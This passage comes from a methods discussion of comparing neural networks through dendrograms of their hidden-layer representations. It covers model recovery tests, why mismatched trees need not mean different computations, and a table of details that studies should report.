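The comparison method also needs testing. In a model recovery test, a researcher generates data from each of several known models and checks whether the method identifies the right one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) ran this test with simulated judgements about triplets of items. The method it tested chose the correct model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets. For dendrograms, one could train some networks to rely on shape and others on texture, then check whether the tree scores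 separate the two groups. If they don't, a high score between two unknown networks can't show which feature they rely on.

### When the trees disagree

A mismatch doesn't show that two networks do different things, even when the stability checks rule out near ties and small samples. The linear network with the reshaped hidden layer, whose tree pairs each animal with a plant, computes the same function as the original. Its animal and plant groups are only 0.42 apart along the animal–plant direction, compared with 1.32 in the original. But moving the canary's vector by 0.42 in that network changes the outputs exactly as moving it by 1.32 does in the original, so both networks use the division equally, although only the original's tree shows it.

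Hard features can cause similar mismatches, because networks trained on the same hard task may represent it in incompatible ways. Researchers often treat the agreement between individuals, or between seeds, as the highest score any model can be expected to reach. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the part individuals don't share may include important steps in the computation as well as noise. A model could reach that score and still lack those steps.

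A researcher who wants to show that two networks behave differently should compare their outputs, including on stimuli unlike the training data. A mismatch between their dendrograms shows that they organise information differently only if it remains after resampling the examples and changing the linkage, and is larger than the usual difference between networks that differ only in their random seed.

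### What to report

Readers can tell which conclusion a comparison supports only if the paper reports the details listed in the table. Sejnowski and Rosenberg report most of the first five items for their NETtalk trees but none of the last three.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Stimuli | How they were chosen and labelled, and the number of examples per leaf |
| Layer | Its position and width, and any scaling of the units |
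| Distance | The formula, and whether it applies to averages or single stimuli |
| Linkage | The rule, the software and how it handles ties |
| Seeds | The number of networks, and anything else that varied |
| Score | Its value for every pair of networks, with the stability of the main branches |
| Chance level | Results of shuffling all stimuli, and of shuffling within categories |
| Baselines | The same score for raw inputs, untrained networks and networks trained on another task |
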